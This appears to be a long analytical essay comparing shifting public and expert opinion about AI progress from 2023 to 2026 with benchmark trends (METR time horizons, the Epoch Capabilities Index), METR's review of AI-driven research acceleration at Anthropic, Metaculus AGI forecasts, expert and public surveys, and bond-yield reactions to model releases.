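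The threshold also differs between jobs. In the example above, it equals the time spent instructing and checking divided by the time the job would otherwise take. Programmers can often check code by running it, while a lawyer may have to read every line of a contract. The same series of models could therefore transform software several years before law, and people in each profession could believe that AI suddenly improved at the moment they first found it useful.

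### Who gains from a dramatic story

OpenAI had raised money on the promise of superintelligence, but GPT-5 also had to serve hundreds of millions of people, most of whom paid nothing. Altman said the company could have built another giant model but didn't have enough chips to offer it to everyone who would want it, so it built one cheaper to run. That was a sensible business decision, but Lambert thinks it made disappointment almost certain among people who had expected a step towards superintelligence. OpenAI still advertised GPT-5 as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

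Companies also time launches to compete for attention. OpenAI's Codex-Max came out the day after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reminded Willison of 2024, when OpenAI's big announcements kept coinciding with Google's. Such timing encourages people to ask which company is ahead that week, which has little to do with how far the field has moved in a year.

Journalists need a change to report. Lambert thinks AI gets more coverage when the story changes than when the technology improves. "AI hits a wall" is a more interesting headline than "GPT-5 continues the trend" because it contradicts two years of excitement. The same habit can lead journalists to overlook good news that doesn't fit the current story. Lovely found that many mainstream news sites hadn't mentioned o3 in the weeks after its announcement, while prominent newspapers were running headlines about a slowdown.

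Other people had reasons to call GPT-5 a failure. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's detractors, supporters of freely downloadable models, and officials in Washington who wanted to sell more American chips abroad and found it convenient if AGI was far off. Within about two weeks, people in Washington who barely used AI were asking the safety advocate Dave Kasten what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Critics of the industry had reputations at stake, and Marcus declared, "My work here is truly done." Mowshowitz also has a stake, since he has warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a plateau would make those warnings less urgent. Having a stake in a conclusion doesn't make it false, but it helps explain why so many people reached confident verdicts about a model that nearly matched the trend.

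### What the disappointed got right

Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI chose the name, made the promises and ran the launch. People who measured GPT-5 against a leap like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were using the standard Altman had given them, and GPT-5 didn't meet it. Anyone who had trusted his predictions should then have trusted them less, including governments and investors, who had to decide how far to rely on such predictions.

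GPT-5 was also evidence against the fastest forecasts of AI progress. After the o3 demonstration in December 2024, some people thought that reasoning models might improve very quickly throughout 2025. Wildeford, who kept his own AGI date, wrote that GPT-5 "should have leapt" if they were right. Lambert thought it weakened arguments for an explosive takeoff, and Mowshowitz agreed that forecasters should put less probability on AGI arriving very soon. Understanding AI reported no big jump in six months and raised the possibility that reasoning models were also reaching diminishing returns.

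The claim that AI progress has reached a plateau is much stronger than the claim that AGI will arrive later than expected. Suppose that before GPT-5's launch someone gave a 20% chance to explosive progress, 60% to steady progress and 20% to a plateau. Suppose they also thought a model as modest as GPT-5 had a 10% chance of appearing under explosive progress, 50% under steady progress and 60% under a plateau. After the launch, they should give explosive progress about 5%, steady progress 68% and a plateau 27%. They should expect AGI later than before, mainly because explosive progress now looks much less likely, but they should still think steady progress more than twice as likely as a plateau.

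## What did the benchmark trends do while opinion moved?

GPT-5 nearly matched the trend in METR's time horizons, which is a reason to doubt that AI had stalled in August 2025, but this argument depends on the trend being reliable. The two measures that go back far enough to compare with three years of changing opinion are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Tasks measured in human time

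A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, while making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. To measure task length, the researchers had professionals with about five years' experience do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful completion times.

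Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the curve predicts about a 36% chance of success on a four-hour task.

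Time horizons measure task difficulty, not how long a model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

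From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's figure, because a task set that is too easy raises every model's horizon together and so distorts the growth rate less.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI deals with the short life of benchmarks. Early models score close to zero on hard tests and recent ones close to 100% on easy tests, so hardly any test can compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-5. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked the tests through models that had taken several of them:

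score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

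A single capability estimate can't capture everything a model does. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall estimates implied and worse on one that uses images. Still, the estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so the two measures mostly agree.

### The scores beside the swings

The table uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to December 2025.

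| Date | What people were saying | Best ECI score by then |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Alarm after GPT-4 | 125.8 (GPT-4) |
| November 2024 | AI has hit a "scaling wall" | 136.4 (o1-mini) |
| January 2025 | Panic over DeepSeek's R1 | 142.3 (o1) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 suggests a plateau | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
| Late November 2025 | Coding agents have begun to work, as programmers later decided | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

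The November 2024 reports that scaling had hit a wall appeared during the steepest rise in the best score since GPT-4. That score rose from 127 in April to 136 in September and 142 by mid-December. The reports were about pre-training, and the scores partly support them on that point. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's much larger model, scored 137 in February 2025, seven points above GPT-4o but five below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier.

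GPT-5 scored only about one point more on the ECI than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released in June 2025, but 24 points more than GPT-4. The best score rose by about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the average pace comes to about 13 points a year on the same scale, so the ECI doesn't show a stall in August 2025 either.

The nearest thing to a stall came much earlier, while people were alarmed. The best score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, a period that began with the open letter calling for a pause. Scores from that time are imprecise, and GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133. GPT-4 had also scored seven points higher than GPT-3.5, so the flat year may reflect the size of OpenAI's lead more than slow progress across the field.

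The turning point that programmers place in November 2025 is just as hard to find in the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, level with GPT-5. It came out three and a half months after GPT-5 and had a 50% longer time horizon, which is about what a seven-month doubling time would produce. Gemini 3 Pro set a record that month, but programmers don't credit that model with the change. They may simply have noticed steady progress crossing a threshold.

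### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster after October 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models' results. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, drawn from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily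 miss a change. The other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, so progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

It was less clear in August 2025 whether the faster pace would last. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that time horizons had doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. He added that the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump at o3, followed by ordinary progress. METR's estimates at the time, 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, fit that reading because they imply a doubling time of about 204 days between the two models.

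Five months later, METR changed its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives o3 a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 137 days. The possible slowdown after o3 was no longer visible, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon also moved from slightly below Wildeford's forecast of 174 minutes to above it, though he had made that forecast for the old tasks.

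### Running out of hard tasks

The revision was so large because METR has little data on long tasks. The new set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Since the start of 2024, the doubling time has been 109 days measured on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones.

Time horizons became even harder to measure in 2026. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Understanding AI explains that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

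In a January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors still defended the long-run slope but had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author also reported a colleague's worry that, if METR has consistently misjudged the length of its untimed long tasks, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. Horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

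Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

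Leading models were crossing the easy stretch at about the time of the 2024 change. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. Some of the apparent speed-up in time horizons may therefore come from measuring tasks in human time. That can't explain all of it, because the ECI doesn't use human times and shows a larger speed-up in the same year. The finding also makes the doublings since early 2025 more impressive.

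*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, agreed that progress had sped up and attributed this to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can't keep growing faster than their total computing power. The essay therefore predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR has since reported the opposite at one company.

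### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

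METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The baseline already includes the first year of reasoning models, so this acceleration, if real, comes on top of the one in 2024.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. He says the public models alone could support that explanation.

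Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research explains about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a part in late 2025.

If that is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of four to nine, or perhaps ten once she allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the two had contributed equally and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and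 computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally in a standard economic model, output rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up needs nine times the labour. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the staff are judging their own productivity, and Cotra regards her own figure as very uncertain.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other AI developers. According to Cotra, who didn't see the full version, the cuts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. However, METR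 says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Did Anthropic's gain arrive late?

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

A third possibility is that Anthropic is now getting the large gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training but had capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores rose later. In August 2025 its best model scored 144 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5, and Anthropic did not match GPT-5 until November. A slow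 period followed by a catch-up would look like an acceleration even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

If AECI behaves like Epoch's public index, Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. From early 2024 to October 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year and OpenAI's by about 15.5. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would gain about 24 points a year, or 11 more than before. Matching OpenAI's earlier pace would account for three of those 11 points, and closing the gap with OpenAI that existed in October 2025 would account for another four. That leaves about four points unexplained, but each score is itself uncertain by several points.

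The published scores can't rule out that most of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up. The best argument against this is that progress should slow once a company has caught up, but METR found Anthropic still moving at the faster pace in October 2026, with no obvious bottleneck ahead. METR may have a strong case that AI caused the acceleration, but it depends on evidence that Anthropic removed.

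### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam also challenges the trends, comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on work inside the companies. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the 80% time horizons of the companies' models. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours. The internal figures are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

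Critics have replied that the ECI is a poor basis for such estimates, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The conversion from ECI scores is imprecise, but with the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, an error of five points changes the horizon by a factor of about two, far less than the 33-fold gap. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, since these compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves.

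Impossible tasks could explain much more. METR's human times come from people who finished the task, but real work includes requests that nobody could complete as written. The earlier model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon about five times shorter than if every task were possible. If 19% are impossible, it is more than 30 times shorter. An 80% horizon from real work therefore means little unless the company also says what share of the tasks were possible.

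A task's measured length also depends on who does it. When METR had contractors make repairs in its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by the time their own experienced staff need, this difference alone could explain a large part of the gap. Naam would still be right that a 20-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a company can hand AI 20 hours of an experienced employee's work.

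A constant gap would delay AI's practical effects without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a little under two years at the pace METR has measured since 2023. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. That record covers only four months at one company. Impossible tasks would also limit the growth of an 80% horizon, and staff may give harder work to better models. But if the slower growth continues, benchmark progress will become a poor guide to progress at work.

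METR's own latest results partly support Naam. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on work that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

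None of these objections shows a stall in November 2024 or August 2025, because the scores kept rising through both months. The speed-up in 2024 is well established for programming and mathematics, since it appears in measures with different weaknesses. A further speed-up at Anthropic since late 2025 is likely, but its size and cause are much less certain. Work that depends on judgment has no comparable series of scores, so someone who saw little progress in that work in 2025 could have been right.

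## How much did crowds, expert panels, the public and bond markets move?

A few groups have answered the same question about AI on several dates, regardless of the news, so their revisions are easier to measure than those of columnists and company executives. Forecasters on Metaculus moved furthest. Their median date for a modest form of AGI went from 2042 to 2026 in about a year. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, commentators announced a plateau and then a breakthrough, but three-quarters of a large expert panel changed their rating of AI's importance by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. The public moved least. Bond investors don't publish forecasts, but yields on long-term US government debt tended to fall by about a tenth of a percentage point around major releases.

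### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has asked two questions about AGI since 2020. A user named Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January of that year. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must do several things a typical college graduate can do to qualify. These include solving the maths section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

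The harder question drops the word "weakly". Its criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces, include a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine, high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot assembling a detailed model Ferrari. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, considers this definition too strict because a system that could do any office job would fail if it couldn't build the car. It also considers the definition too loose, because the tests include no long projects or original science, so a system that passed them all might still be unable to do most remote jobs.

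The median forecast on the easier question started at 2050, when only about 20 people had answered. It was 2032 by August 2020 and 2047 by October 2021, according to a reader of *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022). It had fallen to 2036 by 12 April 2022 and to 2033 six days later, when Scott Alexander wrote about it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022).

The image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and a paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently, which introduced a model called Chinchilla, had just appeared. Alexander didn't think these were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. He found it odd that they should halve forecasters' estimate of the time left until AGI, when the past decade had brought four or five equally exciting advances. He suggested that another cause might be a despairing post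 about AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky had published at the start of the month on LessWrong, a forum many Metaculus forecasters read. The post contained little new about timelines, but it frightened people, and Alexander worried that members of a small community were copying one another's alarm.

The general public could not yet use any of the three systems. When ChatGPT arrived in November and astonished millions of people, the Metaculus forecast hardly changed. Nine days after the launch, the blog New Savanna (2022) concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the forecast, it was "not by much". People who followed the research had already revised their forecasts substantially, months before most users knew about the progress.

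The forecast had fallen much further by spring 2023. Ten days after GPT-4 came out, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported forecasts of a little over two years for weakly general AI and about ten for general AI. The Decoder later gave median dates of January 2026 for weakly general AI and October 2031 for general AI, compared with October 2042 and mid-2057 a year earlier.

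A reader commenting on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to the past predictions for the harder of the two questions. The predicted date was getting earlier by 5.5 years per year, and at that rate it would match the current date in October 2025. Using only predictions made since the start of 2022, the two would match on 31 October 2023. The extrapolation was partly a joke, and the predicted date did stop getting earlier.

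### The later dates of 2025 and the return in 2026

In early 2025 the median forecast for general AI was around the middle of 2030, according to a post excerpted by Longterm Wiki. By June it was July 2033, according to the list of related questions in a copy of Metaculus' *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020). Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* summarises an explanation by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that forecasters brought their dates forward after OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, then pushed them back as the models' limitations became apparent.

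This retreat happened before GPT-5 came out in August. In late October, after two months of articles about a plateau, the Metaculus median was June 2033, one month earlier than it had been in June. The models that programmers later credited with a breakthrough came out in November. By 26 February 2026 the median had moved only to April 2033, but by the middle of the year it had moved much further, to 8 November 2030. In that interval Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and programmers were publishing their belated verdicts on the November models, so the timing doesn't identify a single cause.

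Median dates can mislead, so the last column below shows estimates of the chance the crowd gave to general AI arriving by mid-2033. The estimates come from drawing straight lines between the median and the quartiles, which are the dates by which the crowd gave it a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Estimated chance by mid-2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | 27% |
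| 2023, after GPT-4 | October 2031 | Above 50% |
| Early 2025 | Mid-2030 | 59% |
| June 2025 | July 2033 | 50% |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 50% |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 50% |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 61% |

The figures for April 2022 come from a comment on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022). The comment gave quartiles of 2032 and 2067. By this measure, the chance rose by about 25 points in the year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. Later changes have been much smaller, with a fall of about nine points in the first half of 2025 and a rise of about 11 in the first half of 2026.

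The 2022 and 2026 changes differed much more in years than in probability. The median fell by about 12 years in spring 2022, from mid-2057 to 2045, and by less than two and a half years in 2026. But the 2022 forecast was so spread out that the 12-year drop represented only about 14 points of probability, compared with about 10 points for the 2026 drop.

None of these changes look irrational when movement is compared with uncertainty. The squared revisions in the table add up to about 0.10, while a rational forecaster who started at 27% should expect a total of about 0.20 by the time the question is settled. However, the table's total leaves out any movement between its seven snapshots, and the swings of 2020 and 2021 on the easier question would have added up to more.

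The median forecast for the easier question also moved back during 2025, from 2 May 2027 in July to 17 October 2027 in late October. The passage of time can explain most of this change, so GPT-5 need not be the main cause. In July, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 28 December 2025. Suppose 10 points of that were for the months before late October. When those months passed without such a system, the median had to move to the date by which the July forecast gave a 55% chance. Forecasters gave each month near the median about one percentage point, so that date was about five months after the old median.

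### Who was forecasting

The crowd that gave these answers kept changing. Between mid-March and mid-April 2022, the number of people forecasting when weakly general AI would arrive rose from 284 to 354. Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, pointed out that the median date could have moved earlier because newcomers predicted earlier dates, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The 70 newcomers could have moved the median a lot. The median of 354 forecasts is roughly the 177th. If all the newcomers expected weakly general AI before the old median date, the first 177 forecasts would include their 70 and 107 of the 284 original ones. The new median would therefore fall at the 38th percentile of the original forecasts instead of the 50th. When forecasts are spread over many decades, that could be a difference of several years. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which would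 increase the effect.

By the time of The Decoder's article there were 747 forecasters, so those who had joined since April 2022 outnumbered those who were there before. Newcomers could in principle explain the entire drop in 2022 and 2023, but not much of the change in 2026, because the harder question had about 1,800 forecasters in October 2025 and about 1,900 in mid-2026. Most of that revision must have come from existing forecasters, or from those of them who returned to update their forecasts.

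Different groups gave very different answers to the same question. In April 2022, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2032. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests about world events) used the same definition that year and gave a 25% chance by 2048. That 16-year difference is larger than most of the movements attributed to model releases. The superforecasters knew less about AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in it.

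Even within Metaculus, forecasts on related questions can be inconsistent. In mid-2026, the median date for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the median forecast was that superintelligence would follow 28 months later. Together these put superintelligence around the start of 2030, ten months before the crowd's date for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence. Still, the "Metaculus forecast" a reader comes away with depends on which question they look at.

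The crowd also did poorly at predicting what its own best members would forecast. In July 2020 Metaculus asked what date for AGI its top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When the question closed in late April 2022, the median answer was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The top forecasters' date was June 2030. Only 81 people had answered, and some may not have updated their answers after the events of that April. But by the averaging rule described earlier, anyone who respected the top forecasters should have been trying to predict how their forecast would change.

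### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of newcomers by comparing the same people's answers. In the summer of 2025, its organisers asked members how important AI would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The organisers repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

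Experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. Larger changes nearly cancelled out, with 15% going up by more than a point and 11% going down by that much.

These results suggest more stability than the commentary of those nine months did, but one point on this scale is a big difference. Someone who went from comparing AI to electricity to comparing it to agriculture would have moved no more than one point. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level also rose, from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

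Two surveys can't show how members' views moved in between. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the announcement of Claude Mythos all fell between summer 2025 and the end of the second survey. A panellist who lost confidence in AI progress in August and regained it in January would appear not to have changed their mind. The question was also about AI's effects by 2040, so someone could revise their date for AGI by several years without changing their view of what the world will look like that year.

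The panel's date for AGI is much later than Metaculus's. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. AGI here means a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

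The expert panel gave AGI an 80% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together these give only a 40% chance by 2050, so the likely headline, "experts expect AGI in 2050", isn't quite what the panel said. The panel's answers reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, although they had rated AI's importance lower than the experts did. The panel had not been asked this question before, so the answers don't show whether the date had moved.

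### Surveys of AI researchers

Older surveys of AI researchers include one long period of calm and one abrupt change. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared surveys from 2016 and 2019. The median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2058 in the first and 2060 in the second. (The 2016 figure is usually given as 2061, but Zhang and colleagues recalculated it so that both surveys used the same method of combining answers.)

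The forecasts may look stable partly because the question changed. In 2016 researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The main 2019 sample estimated when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The second standard is easier to meet, so researchers with unchanged views should have given an earlier date. The 2019 date was slightly later, which suggests that researchers had become a little more pessimistic about the pace of progress.

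Zhang and colleagues also asked people from the 2016 survey the original question again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, a shift of that size could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction. Yet researchers in 2019 expected many specific achievements sooner than those in the earlier survey had. They expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 before. Many apparently saw language models improving but didn't conclude that human-level AI was any closer.

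Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by the research project AI Impacts, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and 80,000 Hours concludes that their success surprised researchers as much as everyone else. The Metaculus crowd made its largest revision over roughly the same period. The membership of both groups changed, but turnover is unlikely to explain why both moved so far in the same direction.

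The exact size of the 13-year shift is less meaningful, because asking the same question in a different form can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, as Sarma and colleagues note. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave much earlier dates than those asked for the chance by a given year. The form of the question doesn't explain a change between two surveys that used the same forms, but its effect on the answers shows that many researchers have no firm date in mind. A vivid event such as the release of ChatGPT may easily change their estimates.

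### The public

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public its question about AI's importance. Their average answer rose from 7.18 to 7.25, about a third of the increase among experts. The public had started lower, so the gap between the two groups grew. If each major launch caused a lasting change in what ordinary people expect from AI, nine months with so many launches should have produced a larger change. But good and bad impressions may have cancelled out, or many people may not have followed the news.

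The public is both less impressed and less hopeful than the specialists. Among the public, 42% expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

Worrying about AI is different from expecting it to advance quickly. In a YouGov poll from early April 2023, 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The poll came about three weeks after GPT-4's release and shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, but a single poll can't show whether either event raised concern. That would require asking the same question before the launch, and again a few months later to see whether the concern lasted. The wording also matters, since many people will say they are "somewhat concerned" about a catastrophe that an interviewer has just described, and few of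 them will have thought about when it might happen.

### Bond yields

Investors reveal their expectations through what they buy. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bonds because they pay the same amount whichever company is ahead, while share prices also depend on competition between companies. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up.

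In economic theory, investors who start to expect AI to transform the world should demand higher yields on long-term bonds, because people who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save now. Only greater uncertainty, which encourages people to save as a precaution, should push yields down.

Andrews and Farboodi's study, first published in July 2025 and extended in July 2026, covers 30 model release dates from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They began falling before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

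Interest rates move for many reasons, so the study checked whether random dates would give a similar result. It drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured the change in yields around each set. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds examined. A second test, which shifted the history of yields forwards and backwards against the release dates, gave 8%. With windows of 30 trading days, the figures were 13% and 15%. The evidence is therefore suggestive but fairly weak, although removing any one, two or three releases didn't change the direction of the result.

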